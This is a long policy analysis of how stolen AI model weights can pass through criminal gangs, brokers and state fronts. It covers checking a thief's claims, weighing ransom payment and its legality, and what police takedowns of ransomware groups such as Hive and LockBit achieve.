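# Responding to AI model theft by criminal groups, proxies and deniable intermediaries

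## How a stolen AI model can reach a state through criminals and contractors

An advanced AI model is essentially a set of computer files. The most valuable files hold its weights, the learned numbers that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training a leading model to produce these numbers costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Many companies keep the weights private, so customers send requests to the model over the internet and never hold the files. Model theft means copying the weights without permission. The thief may be an intelligence service, an extortion gang, a hacking contractor or an employee with the right passwords, and the copy may change hands several times before a government laboratory runs it. This indirect route complicates the response because the thieves, the country they live in and the country that benefits may have little connection to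 one another.

### What a thief gets

Anyone with a complete copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model and retrain it to drop its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that drew on more than 100 experts, compares stolen weights with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. It judges the risks similar, except that a stolen model may come without any of the precautions that go with a deliberate release. A company's filters and monitoring for a private model run on its own servers, so they don't cover a stolen copy, and the thief has no customers or reputation to protect.

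Copying a model leaves the original in place. The developer's service keeps running, so no outage reveals the theft. Getting the files back would not restore the company's exclusive control, because a thief who surrenders one copy can always keep another. Open-weight models show how hard a recall is. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which according to Bengio and colleagues puts a real barrier in front of casual users, but people who have already stored the files still have them. It helps the victim that a thief who hopes to sell a stolen model, or to demand a ransom for it, has a reason to keep copies scarce. There may be only a handful of copies for some days or weeks after the theft. This is inferred from incentives, however, and a thief who wants publicity or revenge would behave differently.

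Some thefts yield only an unfinished model, such as a checkpoint, a copy of the weights that developers save during training. Recent gains in ability come increasingly from work that developers do after the initial training, so a checkpoint from before that stage lacks part of what makes the final model valuable. A buyer with skill and computing power could still try to complete the training.

A stolen model also loses value with time. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported estimates that the leading private models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. On those figures, a stolen model gives its holder a lead of some months before a comparable one is free to download. A response that takes two years can still punish the thieves and deter others, but it comes too late to deny anyone that lead.

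Distillation is another way to copy a model, and it doesn't require a break-in. The copier sends a great many requests to a strong "teacher" model, often through ordinary customer accounts, and trains a "student" model on the answers. The student gains some of the teacher's abilities, whereas someone who steals the weights has the model itself. A company that notices distillation can close the accounts before the copying is finished, and it has its own record of the requests. It can't cut off thieves who already have the weights. A laboratory could also distil a stolen model into a new one, which would contain none of the stolen weights.

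### From the thief to the recipient

In a hypothetical case, a gang in Country A breaks into an AI company and copies a model. It sells the copy to a broker in Country B who deals in stolen data and asks few questions. The broker resells it to a software firm in Country C. The firm is a front for a state laboratory in Country D, which funds and directs it and now runs the model.

The gang is the thief. Country A, where the gang works, is the host state, whether or not its government knows about the theft. Country D is the recipient, meaning any state or company that ends up with the model. The broker and the front company are cutouts, go-betweens who make it hard to link the thief to the recipient.

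Whether the theft also has a sponsor, meaning a state that ordered, paid for or supported it, depends on what happened before the break-in. If the laboratory told the broker which model it wanted and paid a deposit, Country D is both sponsor and recipient. If Country A's security service gave the gang passwords, Country A is both host and sponsor, and Country D is only a customer. If the gang looked for a buyer only after the theft, there is no sponsor. The company that lost the model may at first see the same evidence in each case, such as an intrusion, some missing logs and perhaps a ransom note.

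Parts of this chain have counterparts in other kinds of cybercrime. Google researchers have described gangs that hijack companies' paid access to AI models, some of which specialise in breaking in and pass the access to others who resell it (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Those gangs sought credentials and the use of models, which are less valuable than the weights, but some criminals already divide the work between thieves and resellers.

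The best-documented parallel for the front company is North Korean. *Projecting Power*, Mannan's review of Tim Maurer's book *Cyber Mercenaries* (2018), recounts the case of Chosun Expo, which began as a joint venture of the two Koreas to run an e-commerce and lottery website. North Korea kept the business going after South Korea pulled out. According to a US criminal complaint, the company was a front for the North Korean government and employed Park Jin Hyok, one of the hackers whom the United States accused over the 2016 attempt to steal nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank. The hackers got $81 million. A manager ran the company's staff while a separate political attaché watched them. Chosun Expo also did harmless programming for paying customers, so anyone who checked its invoices would have found a real business.

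### How close a state can stand to the hackers

Mannan gives several reasons why states work through outsiders. Hackers outside government often have more experience than the state's own recruits. The state can deny involvement, the operations are cheap and put no soldiers at risk, and a government that maintains close ties with hackers has less reason to fear that they will turn against it. Maurer calls such outsiders proxies if they carry out or directly contribute to an offensive operation that a beneficiary knowingly enables, whether actively or passively. This definition covers a gang whose government deliberately ignores its activities, but not a gang that steals a model on its own initiative and finds a state buyer afterwards, however much the buyer gains.

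Maurer divides relations between states and proxies into delegation, orchestration and sanctioning. In delegation, the state hires hackers and supervises them closely. His main example is the United States, whose Cyber Command screens its contractors, monitors their work and has some of them sit in the same building as their government counterparts. Contractors still have their own interests and may go further than the state wants. This problem is likely to be worse with AI models, because a contractor can deliver the weights and keep a copy to sell.

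Orchestration is a looser arrangement in which the state gives money, training or intelligence to hackers who already share its aims, and relies on those shared aims more than on orders. Maurer puts Iran in this category because the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, began supporting hackers who were already politically committed.

Maurer uses "sanctioning" to mean that a state tolerates hackers without actively helping them. The term has nothing to do with economic sanctions. His standard example is Russia, where he argues that the authorities do not mind what hackers do as long as they do it abroad. In 2007, after Estonia decided to move a Soviet-era statue out of the centre of its capital, a pro-Russian youth movement cut Estonians off from banks, newspapers and government websites. By Maurer's account, the Russian government knowingly let this happen.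 Sanctioning is one point on a scale of relations between states and hackers, and a state can move along the scale or use several kinds of relation at once.

Jason Healey's *Beyond Attribution* (2012) had already set out a finer scale, the spectrum of state responsibility, which grades what a government did about an attack. Healey complained that analysts were fixated on tracing the attacking machines, which rarely succeeded, when policymakers mostly needed to know which nation to blame. His spectrum runs from attacks that the state prohibits to attacks in which outsiders and government forces work as one. *From Protest to Power Plant* (Derbyshire, Selck-Paulsson and colleagues, 2025), a study of politically motivated hackers, lists "ignored", "encouraged" and "coordinated" among the steps between. The table applies these five steps to an invented theft and pairs each with the nearest of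 Maurer's categories. The match is rough because Healey grades blame, while Maurer describes how the parties organise their dealings.

| Step on Healey's spectrum | Invented example | Nearest category in Maurer |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Police in the host state raid the gang as soon as the victim's government sends them its address | None; the gang is not a proxy |
| Ignored | The police have known the address for years and leave the gang alone because it robs only foreigners | Sanctioning |
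| Encouraged | A minister praises patriots who "bring home" foreign AI, and the gang takes the hint | Sanctioning, close to orchestration |
| Coordinated | An intelligence officer gives the gang a list of AI companies and some working passwords, and lets it keep any ransom | Orchestration |
| Integrated | Hackers from a private contractor and military officers carry out a single operation to copy one particular model | Delegation |

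Healey's approach is attractive in practice because a government can press the host state without first identifying the individual hacker, and the host state is often well placed to stop a continuing attack. After a theft, however, the harm continues somewhere else. In the invented chain, the laboratory in Country D would still have the model even if Country A arrested the whole gang.

Investigators can also read too much into a gang's sympathies. Derbyshire and colleagues distinguish a group's alignment with a state (whether its acts and ideology fit the state's aims) from the state's involvement in what the group does. Alignment is often easy to see because many such groups announce their loyalties, but involvement is much harder to establish. If a gang declares loyalty to its government and robs only that government's rivals, this is evidence of its politics, and perhaps of whom it is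 afraid to rob at home, but it is weak evidence that anyone in government asked the gang to steal a model.

### Why the thief's identity narrows the response

Diplomatic protests, sanctions against a government and countermeasures all need a state as their target. A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act, such as suspending a treaty obligation, that a wronged state may take to make the responsible state comply with its own obligations. The wronged state may direct it only against the responsible state, so a Hoover Institution paper on attributing cyberattacks concludes that attribution has to come first. International law does not settle whether a government needs the same certainty for milder steps, which are probably more common.

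Criminal law needs a suspect whom the police can arrest or a server they can seize, in a country that is willing to help. Proving who the thieves are is of limited use if their home state will not hand them over, but the police may still be able to seize their servers, because gangs often rent machines abroad. Sanctions can also name people and companies. After the interference in the 2016 US elections, for example, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on five entities and nineteen individuals. Sanctions hurt most when the target has money or customers in the country that imposes them.

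The responses open to the victim's government therefore depend on who was behind the theft. If Country D ordered the break-in, the victim's government can treat it as a dispute between states. If Country D only bought the model from a broker, it is not responsible for the break-in, and the dispute is about what it did with stolen property. If no state was involved, the victim's government has only the police tools and requests for help to the governments of Countries B and C, which may know nothing of the theft but can obtain the company registers and bank records.

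It may take months to find out which of these is true. Tracing an intrusion to a server in a country does not show that the country's government was involved, and even a proven link to the government may not meet the legal tests of control. Maurer considers those tests too demanding to be useful in most cases governments face. He advises states to expect to influence one another's behaviour rather than dictate it.

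### The record so far and the order of decisions

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of model weight theft, though companies may have missed thefts or not disclosed them. Partial cases followed in 2026. Claims Journal reported in *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) that an October breach at Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses, reached some customers' "incomplete models". Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, described code on sale that resembled an earlier leak from the French developer Mistral. With so little evidence, anyone planning a response has to reason from ransomware, state-linked hacking and large-scale distillation, which are all imperfect guides. For instance, a ransomware victim often wants its systems working again, but a victim of model theft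 never lost the use of them.

The company first has to find out whether the thieves have a working model, since every later step depends on this, and decide how to answer any ransom demand. Police and hosting companies then go after the servers and copies, which they have the best chance of reaching while there are still few of them. Arrests usually take longer, and a suspect's messages and payment records may give the first real evidence of a sponsor. Governments can then judge whether a state is legally responsible and, if none is, how far they may still act abroad. If a suspiciously similar model appears, technical comparison can help show whether its makers built it from the stolen one. A government will want to know this before it confronts a state that may have obtained the model second-hand, but it will often have to choose a response while it still only suspects that state's role.

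These decisions overlap and can conflict. A premature seizure may warn the broker and leave investigators unable to track the buyer, but watching the broker for longer gives him more time to sell another copy.

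## Checking what was taken and answering a ransom demand

A company that suspects a theft has to find out whether the thieves hold a working copy of its model, but it will often have to answer a ransom demand before it finishes investigating. The hackers who advertised Mistral's code in May 2026 set a deadline of one week. That autumn, Fireworks AI took 34 days after spotting an intruder to announce that the exposed data included some customers' model weights.

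### Whether the claim is true

In the May offer, a group called TeamPCP asked a negotiable price of $25,000 for about 450 repositories (folders of source code), roughly 5 GB in all, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. The group said they contained code for training, fine-tuning, testing and delivering models. It promised to sell to only one buyer, invited Mistral to be that buyer, and threatened to publish everything for free if nobody paid within the week.

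Outsiders couldn't tell at first whether the data for sale was real, and Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* found no public evidence that it was. But there had been an intrusion. TeamPCP had planted malicious code in TanStack, a popular set of free programming tools. Mistral (2026) traced its own incident to a developer's device and to a worm, which published tampered versions of the software packages that customers use to connect to Mistral's models. These versions stayed online for about three hours on the night of 11 May. Mistral found no impact on its wider infrastructure. In a statement quoted by TechRadar, it confirmed that the hackers had compromised a code management system, but said that the affected data was not part of its core repositories and that its hosted services, user data and research environments were safe. MITRE, a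 US non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of hackers' methods, lists Mistral's source code among the things TeamPCP has stolen.

So TeamPCP probably did have some of Mistral's code, but how much that code matters is still in dispute. The offer, as TechRadar reports it, did not include weights.

A second offer appeared on a forum on 17 September, and Mistral denied any intrusion, according to Baba Aissa's *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* (2026). Amir noted that the code on sale looked much like the May material, so the seller and Mistral may both have been telling the truth, since the code could be genuine but stolen four months earlier. Australian police had arrested two alleged leading members of TeamPCP on 26 August, according to Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026). If the September code did come from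 the May theft, those arrests had not stopped it from being offered for sale.

A victim can often work out when the thief copied such an archive, because repositories usually record when programmers made each change. If the newest change in the seller's sample is from early May, and the company's programmers have made hundreds since, the thief almost certainly copied the code in May.

A long silence does not prove safety either. The security firm CrowdSec (2026) learned only on 16 September that someone had exposed its private source code in May. It confirmed the report within a day. Most of the leaked code had changed substantially by then, which limited the damage, but a company whose weights had circulated for four months would have lost much of its chance to contain them.

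A sample of weights chosen by the thieves proves little, since they may have only that sample. The company can instead ask the thieves about random stretches of its model file, sending a fresh random number with each request. The thieves must answer with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the stretch and the random number, which they can't produce without having the stretch. The company checks each answer against its own copy. Thieves who lack 10% of the file have a 90% chance of passing one check, but only about a 0.5% chance (0.9^50) of passing fifty. Cryptographers devised such tests so that customers could check that a storage firm still had their files. The test works only if the thieves have kept the files in their original format and cooperate, and a pass doesn't reveal how many other copies exist.

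### What the size of a file rules out

Arithmetic alone is enough to disprove some claims. The table's example is a model with one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), stored at one byte each.

| Quantity | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | 10^12 parameters × 1 byte | 1 TB |
| Time to copy at 1 Gbit/s | 8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^9 bits per second = 8,000 seconds | about 2.2 hours |
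| AI chips needed to load it, at 141 GB of memory each | 1,000 GB ÷ 141 GB = 7.1 | 8 |
| Largest model that fits in a 5 GB archive | 5 × 10^9 bytes ÷ 1 byte | 5 billion parameters |

TeamPCP's 5 GB archive could therefore have held at most half a percent of such a model. To fit the whole model into 5 GB, the thieves would have had to store each parameter in 0.04 bits, whereas developers who shrink models to run on small machines commonly use about four. The asking price also suggests that the thieves did not have a leading model, since a seller who knew he had one would be unlikely to start at $25,000.

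The theft of even a small file can do harm. Many businesses customise a freely available model by training a LoRA adapter, a small file of changes that the user loads on top of the published weights. An adapter may take up less than a gigabyte, but since anyone can download the rest, a thief who has the adapter has the whole customised model. Source code may also contain passwords for the storage where a company keeps its weights, so a thief with 5 GB of code could use it to steal the weights too. The company should change every password and key in the stolen code before disputing the code's value.

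A terabyte leaving in a single night stands out to investigators reading network logs, if the company records outgoing traffic. A patient thief could instead send 50 GB a day for 20 days. He could also copy the files between accounts at the same cloud provider. The data would then never cross the company's own network, and only the provider's records would show the transfer. A full training checkpoint is usually several times larger than the weights alone, because it also holds the data the training software needs to resume.

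Hardware is a weak barrier to using the model. A gang can rent a standard server with eight chips, whose combined memory (8 × 141 GB) holds the one-terabyte model and leaves 128 GB for its working memory. Serving thousands of customers or retraining the model takes far more hardware. Encryption protects the model better, because if the company encrypted the files and kept the keys elsewhere, a thief without the keys can't read them. A thief also needs software that fits the model's design, so the weights and code are worth more together.

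A large amount of stolen data doesn't necessarily include a model, either. Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data to companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, confirmed a breach in the spring of 2026. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken as much as 4 TB, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). Four models of the size in the table would fit into that space, but the gang described source code and database records, and the samples it published appeared to include Slack messages, support tickets and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Unconfirmed reports suggested that the thieves also had customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. Such material could help a rival train a better model, but it isn't itself a model that anyone can run.

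### Why the list of stolen items grows

Fireworks noticed on 6 October that someone was misusing its internal credentials. Three days later, it reported in its first bulletin that the intruder had reached passwords and access keys that a limited number of customers had stored for testing jobs. It had no evidence at that point of access to customers' models or datasets. By its update of 9 November, investigators from Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had found that the intruder also reached account and billing information, as well as secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights from a limited set of accounts. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) summarises both the bulletin and the update.

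The update also disclosed a second intrusion. On 23 October attackers hit a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day they used the provider to get into those machines and run their own program, which exposed more customer data. Fireworks saw no successful unauthorised access from 25 October onwards.

News reports differ on which intrusion exposed the weights. Claims Journal attributes the "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" to the early October breach, and David's summary of the update follows the same order. Greig mentions datasets and other AI-related data only after describing the second intrusion. Lazzaroni (2026), in *Notion AI*, notes that Fireworks has not fully explained which intrusion exposed which data. The first intrusion most likely exposed the weights. If so, further investigation overturned the company's early finding of no evidence.

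"Incomplete" is ambiguous too. It could mean part of a finished model, which is of little use to a thief without the rest, or all of an unfinished one, which a thief can run and perhaps train further. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) uses the second meaning and describes the weights as unfinished. To judge its loss, an affected customer needs to know the names and sizes of the exposed files and what stage training had reached.

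On 2 November, Fireworks told Notion, an office software maker and Fireworks customer, that the attackers had viewed a dataset, which at first seemed to contain only invented test data. Notion cut its connections the next morning. On 6 November Fireworks warned that real users' data might be involved, and two days later it confirmed there was a second dataset, in which Notion found transcripts of conversations with its AI assistant. Lazzaroni puts the share of affected workspaces at under 1%.

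Alarms may not detect a theft. Uber, which also traced a data breach to Fireworks, said its alerts never went off because the attacker used valid credentials belonging to the supplier. In the first week, a statement that there is "no evidence of access to the weights" mostly reflects how far the investigators have got. A company can honestly make that statement, but it should plan for the possibility that the statement is wrong.

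### Who else may have a copy

The group that breaks in is often not the group that asks for money. In the Mercor case, TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free tool that connects programs to AI services, and Mercor described itself as one of thousands of companies affected. Lapsus$ then claimed to have the data. Nolan could not establish how Lapsus$ had got it, though researchers at the security firm Wiz believed the two groups had begun to work together. MITRE records that TeamPCP has announced partnerships with the ransomware groups Vect and CipherForce. If a victim negotiates with one of these groups, any of its partners may have a copy that that group doesn't control or even know about.

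Stolen keys can also expose other companies and their users. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reported that a key it had issued to Fireworks gave access to a store of records from its coding agents. Some records contained passwords, which someone used on 29 October to serve a tampered software extension to Cursor's users for about 11 hours. David cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused the incidents at Uber, Cursor and Notion.

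The thieves' motive gives some indication of whether they understand what they took. Fireworks links the activity to a financially motivated group that resells stolen access to AI models. Greig cites Google investigators who saw such hijacking run up more than $100,000 in charges in a day at a single victim. A gang in that business may have picked up model weights along the way without knowing their value. If so, the victim has some hope of containing the weights, but only until a more knowledgeable buyer, possibly a state, examines the stolen data.

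### What a ransom buys

Ransomware gangs have traditionally sold a key that unlocks the victim's files. A victim can check within hours that the key works, and the gang has a reason to supply a good one because future victims may hear about a bad one. *ENCFORGE*, a program that the security firm Sysdig described in July 2026, extends this practice to AI. It encrypts about 180 types of file, including checkpoints, finished weights and training datasets. Sysdig puts the cost of redoing the training lost since the last clean backup at $75,000 to $500,000 per model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*. Recovery takes longer if the training data was on the same machine. A victim with a recent backup out of the attacker's reach has little reason to buy the key.

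The operator, which Sysdig calls JadePuffer, uses a language model to run its attacks. When its first attempt to deliver the program failed, the operator rewrote its method six times in under five and a half minutes and succeeded. It had attacked the same server before and returned through a flaw that US authorities had been warning about since May 2025. A victim who pays but doesn't fix the flaw may therefore be attacked again. Sysdig found nothing in *ENCFORGE* that copies data out and no website for leaking it. This makes theft less likely in that attack but doesn't rule it out, because the operator had also collected passwords on the way in.

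Someone who demands a ransom for a copied model is selling a promise to delete the copy. In its May offer, TeamPCP promised to "shred" Mistral's repositories permanently if the company paid, according to PixelMind AI's *TeamPCP Hackers Put 450 Mistral AI Repos and 5GB of Source Code*. Nobody can verify such a deletion, because a video of files disappearing from one disk doesn't show whether copies remain on others.

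The best evidence on promises to delete stolen data comes from ordinary data theft. When Britain's National Crime Agency and its partners seized the servers of the ransomware gang LockBit in February 2024, they found data from victims who had already paid. US prosecutors later accused the gang's leader of keeping such copies after telling victims he would delete them. The authorities did not publish the share of paying victims whose data the gang had kept, so it is unclear how often the gang broke its promises.

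PowerSchool, an American supplier of school software, paid thieves who had taken student and teacher records in December 2024. It received assurances that the data had been deleted, and what looked like evidence of the deletion. In May 2025, someone used data from the same theft to extort individual school districts that were PowerSchool customers.

In 2024, Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims in the United States, paid a $22 million ransom to the gang known as ALPHV. The hacker who had carried out the break-in complained that the gang had cheated him of his share and that he still had the data. A second gang then demanded another payment. If a model thief works with partners, a victim who pays one of them could likewise find that another still has the model and demands more money.

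Extortion victims seem to be paying less often. Coveware, a firm that negotiates with extortionists for victims, reported that 23% of the victims it dealt with paid in the third quarter of 2025, compared with 85% at the start of 2019. Where the thieves had copied data without locking anything, 19% paid. These figures cover only Coveware's own cases, which may not be typical, and a company that has lost a leading AI model has more at stake than most of those victims did.

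### Why one company may still want to pay

Paying can still make sense to a victim who doubts the thieves' promise. Suppose, using invented figures, that the thieves want $10 million and the company would lose $200 million if its model spread. The company estimates a 60% chance of that happening if it refuses to pay.

| Choice | Chance that the model spreads | Expected loss from spread | Ransom | Total |
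|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 60% | $120 million | none | $120 million |
| Pay, with some effect | 45% | $90 million | $10 million | $100 million |
| Pay, with little effect | 58% | $116 million | $10 million | $126 million |

In the middle row, the company sees a nearly even chance that the thieves will cheat or that a copy has already got away, but paying still saves it $20 million on average. A company gains on average from paying if the ransom is smaller than the loss multiplied by the amount that paying lowers the chance of spread. Here it breaks even if paying lowers that chance by five percentage points. At TeamPCP's price of $25,000, almost any reduction would be enough, so a company that refuses such an offer must have reasons other than the cost.

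The case for paying is stronger than the figures show. Gangs that expect to extort others have a reputation to protect, and some probably do keep their word. Even a delay is valuable, because a stolen model loses its lead within months. If a thief holds the files for six months and then breaks the promise, the victim has still received most of what it paid for. Directors also owe a duty to their own company, and it is a lot to ask them to accept a large loss so that others will suffer fewer thefts.

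However, paying a ransom can hurt later victims. If a $10 million ransom leads to $30 million of expected losses for them, companies as a group are $10 million worse off, even though the one that paid is $20 million better off. This is the usual argument for outlawing payment, but it is weaker if the model is dangerous to the public. If the model's spread would do a further $100 million of harm to people outside the company, lowering the chance of spread by 15 percentage points prevents another $15 million of expected harm. Payment then leaves everyone together $5 million better off. The result depends heavily on guesses, above all about how much a payment changes what the thieves do.

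Paying a ransom for a stolen model may change very little. If a gang publishes a victim's files after being paid, everyone can see that it broke its promise. If it quietly sells the weights to a laboratory, the victim may never find out, and the gang's reputation survives. A ransom can therefore lower the risk of a public leak while barely changing the risk of a secret sale. A company that mainly fears a well-funded rival or a foreign state is probably closer to the bottom row of the table than to the middle one.

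Repeat demands tilt the balance further against paying. The thieves keep what they sold, and they now know that the victim pays.

### When paying breaks the law

No general US federal law forbids a private company from paying a ransom, but sanctions law forbids payments to people and groups on the Treasury's list. The Treasury's sanctions office said in a September 2021 advisory that liability is strict, so it can fine a company that neither knew nor had reason to know that the money was going to a listed person. Insurers, negotiators and payment firms that help are also at risk. Fines can reach twice the value of the payment or more. A company may apply for a licence to pay, but the office starts from a presumption of refusal.

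Criminals change names and partners, so a victim with a week to decide may struggle to tell whether it would be paying a sanctioned group. The United States put the Russian gang Evil Corp under sanctions in 2019, and the security firm Mandiant reported in 2022 that hackers linked to the gang had switched to LockBit's software, probably so that victims would not recognise them. A company that has checked the name on the ransom note may therefore still be paying a sanctioned partner. If the thieves are working for North Korea, US law bars almost any payment. Under the advisory, the US sanctions office treats a prompt and complete report to the police as a strong mitigating factor, and is then more likely to close the matter without a public penalty. A company considering payment should therefore call the police first.

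Britain's sanctions office has been able to impose civil fines on the same strict basis since June 2022. In July 2025 the UK government announced plans to ban ransom payments by public bodies and by operators of critical national infrastructure, such as energy suppliers and hospitals. Other businesses would have to notify the authorities before paying, so that officials could advise them and warn them if the money might reach a sanctioned group. The government also proposed compulsory reporting of attacks, with a first report due within 72 hours. An AI developer would probably face the duty to notify rather than the ban, unless the law came to classify it as critical national infrastructure.

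A ban on ransom payments works best when only the victim would pay. Nobody else wants the key to a hospital's locked files, so a gang that can't collect from hospitals has to make money some other way. A stolen model has other potential buyers, and the ban wouldn't affect sales to them. It might even push a gang towards the secret sale that the victim fears most. But it would also remove the easiest way to make money from a stolen model. Selling one is harder because finding a buyer who has the computing power to use it and can pay discreetly takes time and exposes the seller to informers and undercover police.

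A company that has decided not to pay can keep talking to the thieves. A negotiator can ask for the possession test, question the price and ask for more time, and each exchange may give the police an account name, a payment address or a server to trace. The company should agree with the police beforehand on what the negotiator may offer, because thieves who suspect a trap may publish the files or move them before anyone can find the machines that hold them.

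## Seizing the thieves' servers and removing copies

Police who learn where a gang keeps its stolen files can attempt a takedown, an operation that seizes or disables the group's servers, accounts and money. They have often used takedowns against ransomware gangs and other criminal services, but no force has publicly reported one aimed at a stolen AI model, so the evidence comes mostly from those other cases.

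### How a takedown works

To get into a gang's servers, investigators may obtain a password from an informant, exploit a flaw in the gang's own software, or persuade the gang's hosting company to help. They then map the network by following connection logs, hosting bills and cryptocurrency payments from one machine to the next. The gang's public website often sits on a cheap machine that only forwards traffic to the machine holding the data, which may be in another country. Investigators also look for backups, because a gang that still has one can be back online within days.

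A judge may then issue a search warrant for a server and an order requiring an internet registry to point the gang's domain name at a police page. For machines abroad, police usually ask foreign colleagues, often through the EU agencies Europol and Eurojust, to obtain their own orders. *What To Do Against Ransomware?* (Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, 2024) cites a public prosecutor as saying that the legal code did not explicitly describe takedowns. Prosecutors in that jurisdiction had to consider the nature and location of each server, and whether the step was proportionate.

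On the chosen day, all the partners act at about the same time so that the gang can't move its data to another country. Hosting firms disconnect the servers and police copy the disks. Officers can take cryptocurrency if they have found the secret keys that control it. Otherwise, they ask an exchange to freeze the account.

Police then publicise what they have done, often on the gang's own website. Ransomware gangs rely on trust between people who have never met, since a hacker who breaks into a company has to believe the gang will pay him his share. If police show they have been reading the gang's messages, its partners may start to suspect one another.

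### Hive

Hive leased its ransomware to other hackers for a share of each ransom. The FBI got into its network in late July 2022 and kept its access for about six months. According to The Record's *We hacked the hackers*, agents had hidden access to the control panel that Hive's operators used, so they could see whom the gang was attacking and copy the keys to unlock victims' files. They gave more than 300 keys to victims under attack and over 1,000 to earlier victims, according to Compliance Chief 360's *DoJ and FBI Thwart $130M in Ransom Demands by Hive Ransomware Group*. The FBI shut the network down in January 2023 with German and Dutch help.

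Hive had attacked more than 1,500 victims in over 80 countries, and the U.S. Department of Justice credits the operation with sparing victims $130 million in ransom demands. The actual saving was probably smaller, because many victims refuse to pay or negotiate a lower price. If 40% of victims would have paid in full, for example, the operation saved $52 million. But the FBI found victims it would otherwise never have heard from. Its director said at the time that only about a fifth of Hive's victims had reported the attacks.

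After the takedown, Hive posted nothing more on its leak site, where it had published the data of victims who wouldn't pay. However, Meurs and colleagues report that Hive's operators said they had sold their ransomware to another group, Hunters International, which emerged about nine months after the takedown. The ransomware is the closest parallel in this case to a stolen model, because both are files that are useful to whoever has a copy, and seizing Hive's servers did not keep it from a new owner.

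### Operation Cronos

LockBit ran a similar business on a larger scale. The gang took 20% of each ransom, and the hackers who used its software, known as affiliates, kept the rest. The security firm Trend Micro attributes 25% to 33% of ransomware attacks in 2023 to LockBit. Holyrood reports that the case against the gang began in April 2022 at the request of the French authorities. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) led the operation that followed.

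In February 2024, police took control of LockBit's main platform. *LockBit Ransomware Disrupted* (Riehle, 2024) reports that they took down 34 servers in eight countries, froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts, closed 14,000 rogue accounts and arrested two people. Europol linked the rogue accounts to the gang's infrastructure and to the theft of victims' data, so anyone looking for a stolen model would want to search such accounts first.

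The police then took over LockBit's leak site and used it to announce arrests, unmask affiliates and publish details of the gang's cryptocurrency. The consultancy S-RM (2024) argues that such exposure has made criminals warier of one another and harder to organise. Gangs constantly change members but keep the same name, so damage to the name's reputation can last longer than the effect of any one arrest.

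Cronos did lasting damage to LockBit's business but did not close it. LockBit's share of ransomware incidents fell from nearly 20% in 2023 to 1.4% by the end of 2024, according to figures from the security firm Huntress in SC Media UK. *Inside LockBit* (2025) cites an estimate that its revenue fell by almost 80%. But the gang had a new leak site within a week of Cronos and stayed active throughout 2024. Police seized nine more servers that autumn, and LockBit has since released two new versions of its software.

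### How long the effect lasts

In the broadest comparison of ransomware operations, Meurs and colleagues collected data on 12,250 victims whom 134 groups had named on leak sites up to March 2024, and on 29 interventions against such groups. In 12 cases, the group had stopped or changed its name before the intervention. The table divides the other 17 by whether the intervention included seizing a leak site.

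| Intervention | Group continued | Group stopped | Group changed its name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included a takedown | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Arrests, sanctions, frozen funds or free decryption tools only | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Takedowns do better here, but the numbers are very small. Many groups would also have stopped anyway, since Meurs and colleagues cite an estimate that the average ransomware strain lasted only 70 days in 2022. Their test doesn't account for this, because it compares the share of groups that stopped with a baseline of zero. The study also doesn't measure how long a lull lasts, and its data on LockBit end two weeks after Cronos. Among groups that carried on, the fall in victims was not statistically significant.

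A gang that survives a seizure can also become more dangerous. After the FBI seized the ALPHV gang's website in December 2023, the gang told its affiliates they could now attack hospitals. The attack on Change Healthcare followed two months later.

The best measurement of how long seizures disrupt a criminal service comes from *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025), which studied police action against "booters", websites that flood a target with traffic for a fee. A first wave of seizures in December 2022 cut such attacks worldwide by 20–40%, but for six weeks at most. A second wave in May 2023 had almost no effect. Booters are probably easier to rebuild than a ransomware business. Qakbot, a network of infected computers that ransomware gangs used to get into companies, took nearly three months to rebuild after its takedown, according to ITPro's *History tells us ALPHV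 will likely recover from recent takedown*.

Police have responded with more frequent operations. Operation Endgame, an international campaign against the malware that gangs use to break into systems, targeted Bumblebee and TrickBot in May 2025. Lawfare notes that police had already targeted both a year earlier. In July 2025 police seized the ransomware group BlackSuit's servers and about $1 million in cryptocurrency, and took down more than 100 servers of the pro-Russian group NoName057(16). In January 2026 US authorities seized RAMP, a Russian-language forum where ransomware gangs recruited partners.

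These operations have not reduced ransomware overall. Gangs posted a record number of victims on leak sites in 2025, according to Google Cloud, as two established groups, Qilin and Akira, replaced those that had collapsed. The market has also split into many smaller groups that deal directly with one another instead of through big platforms, according to an NCA officer quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*. *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account* (Hakmeh, Moynihan and Prakash, 2026) concludes that hackers recover because governments too often fail to act against their hosting companies, payment services and cryptocurrency exchanges.

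The owner of a stolen model has a narrower aim than ending ransomware. A stolen model loses its lead within months, so delaying its sale by six weeks would help, and delaying it by three months would help a great deal. But a takedown delays only the people whose servers it seizes, and doesn't slow a buyer who already has a copy.

### What changes when the loot is a model

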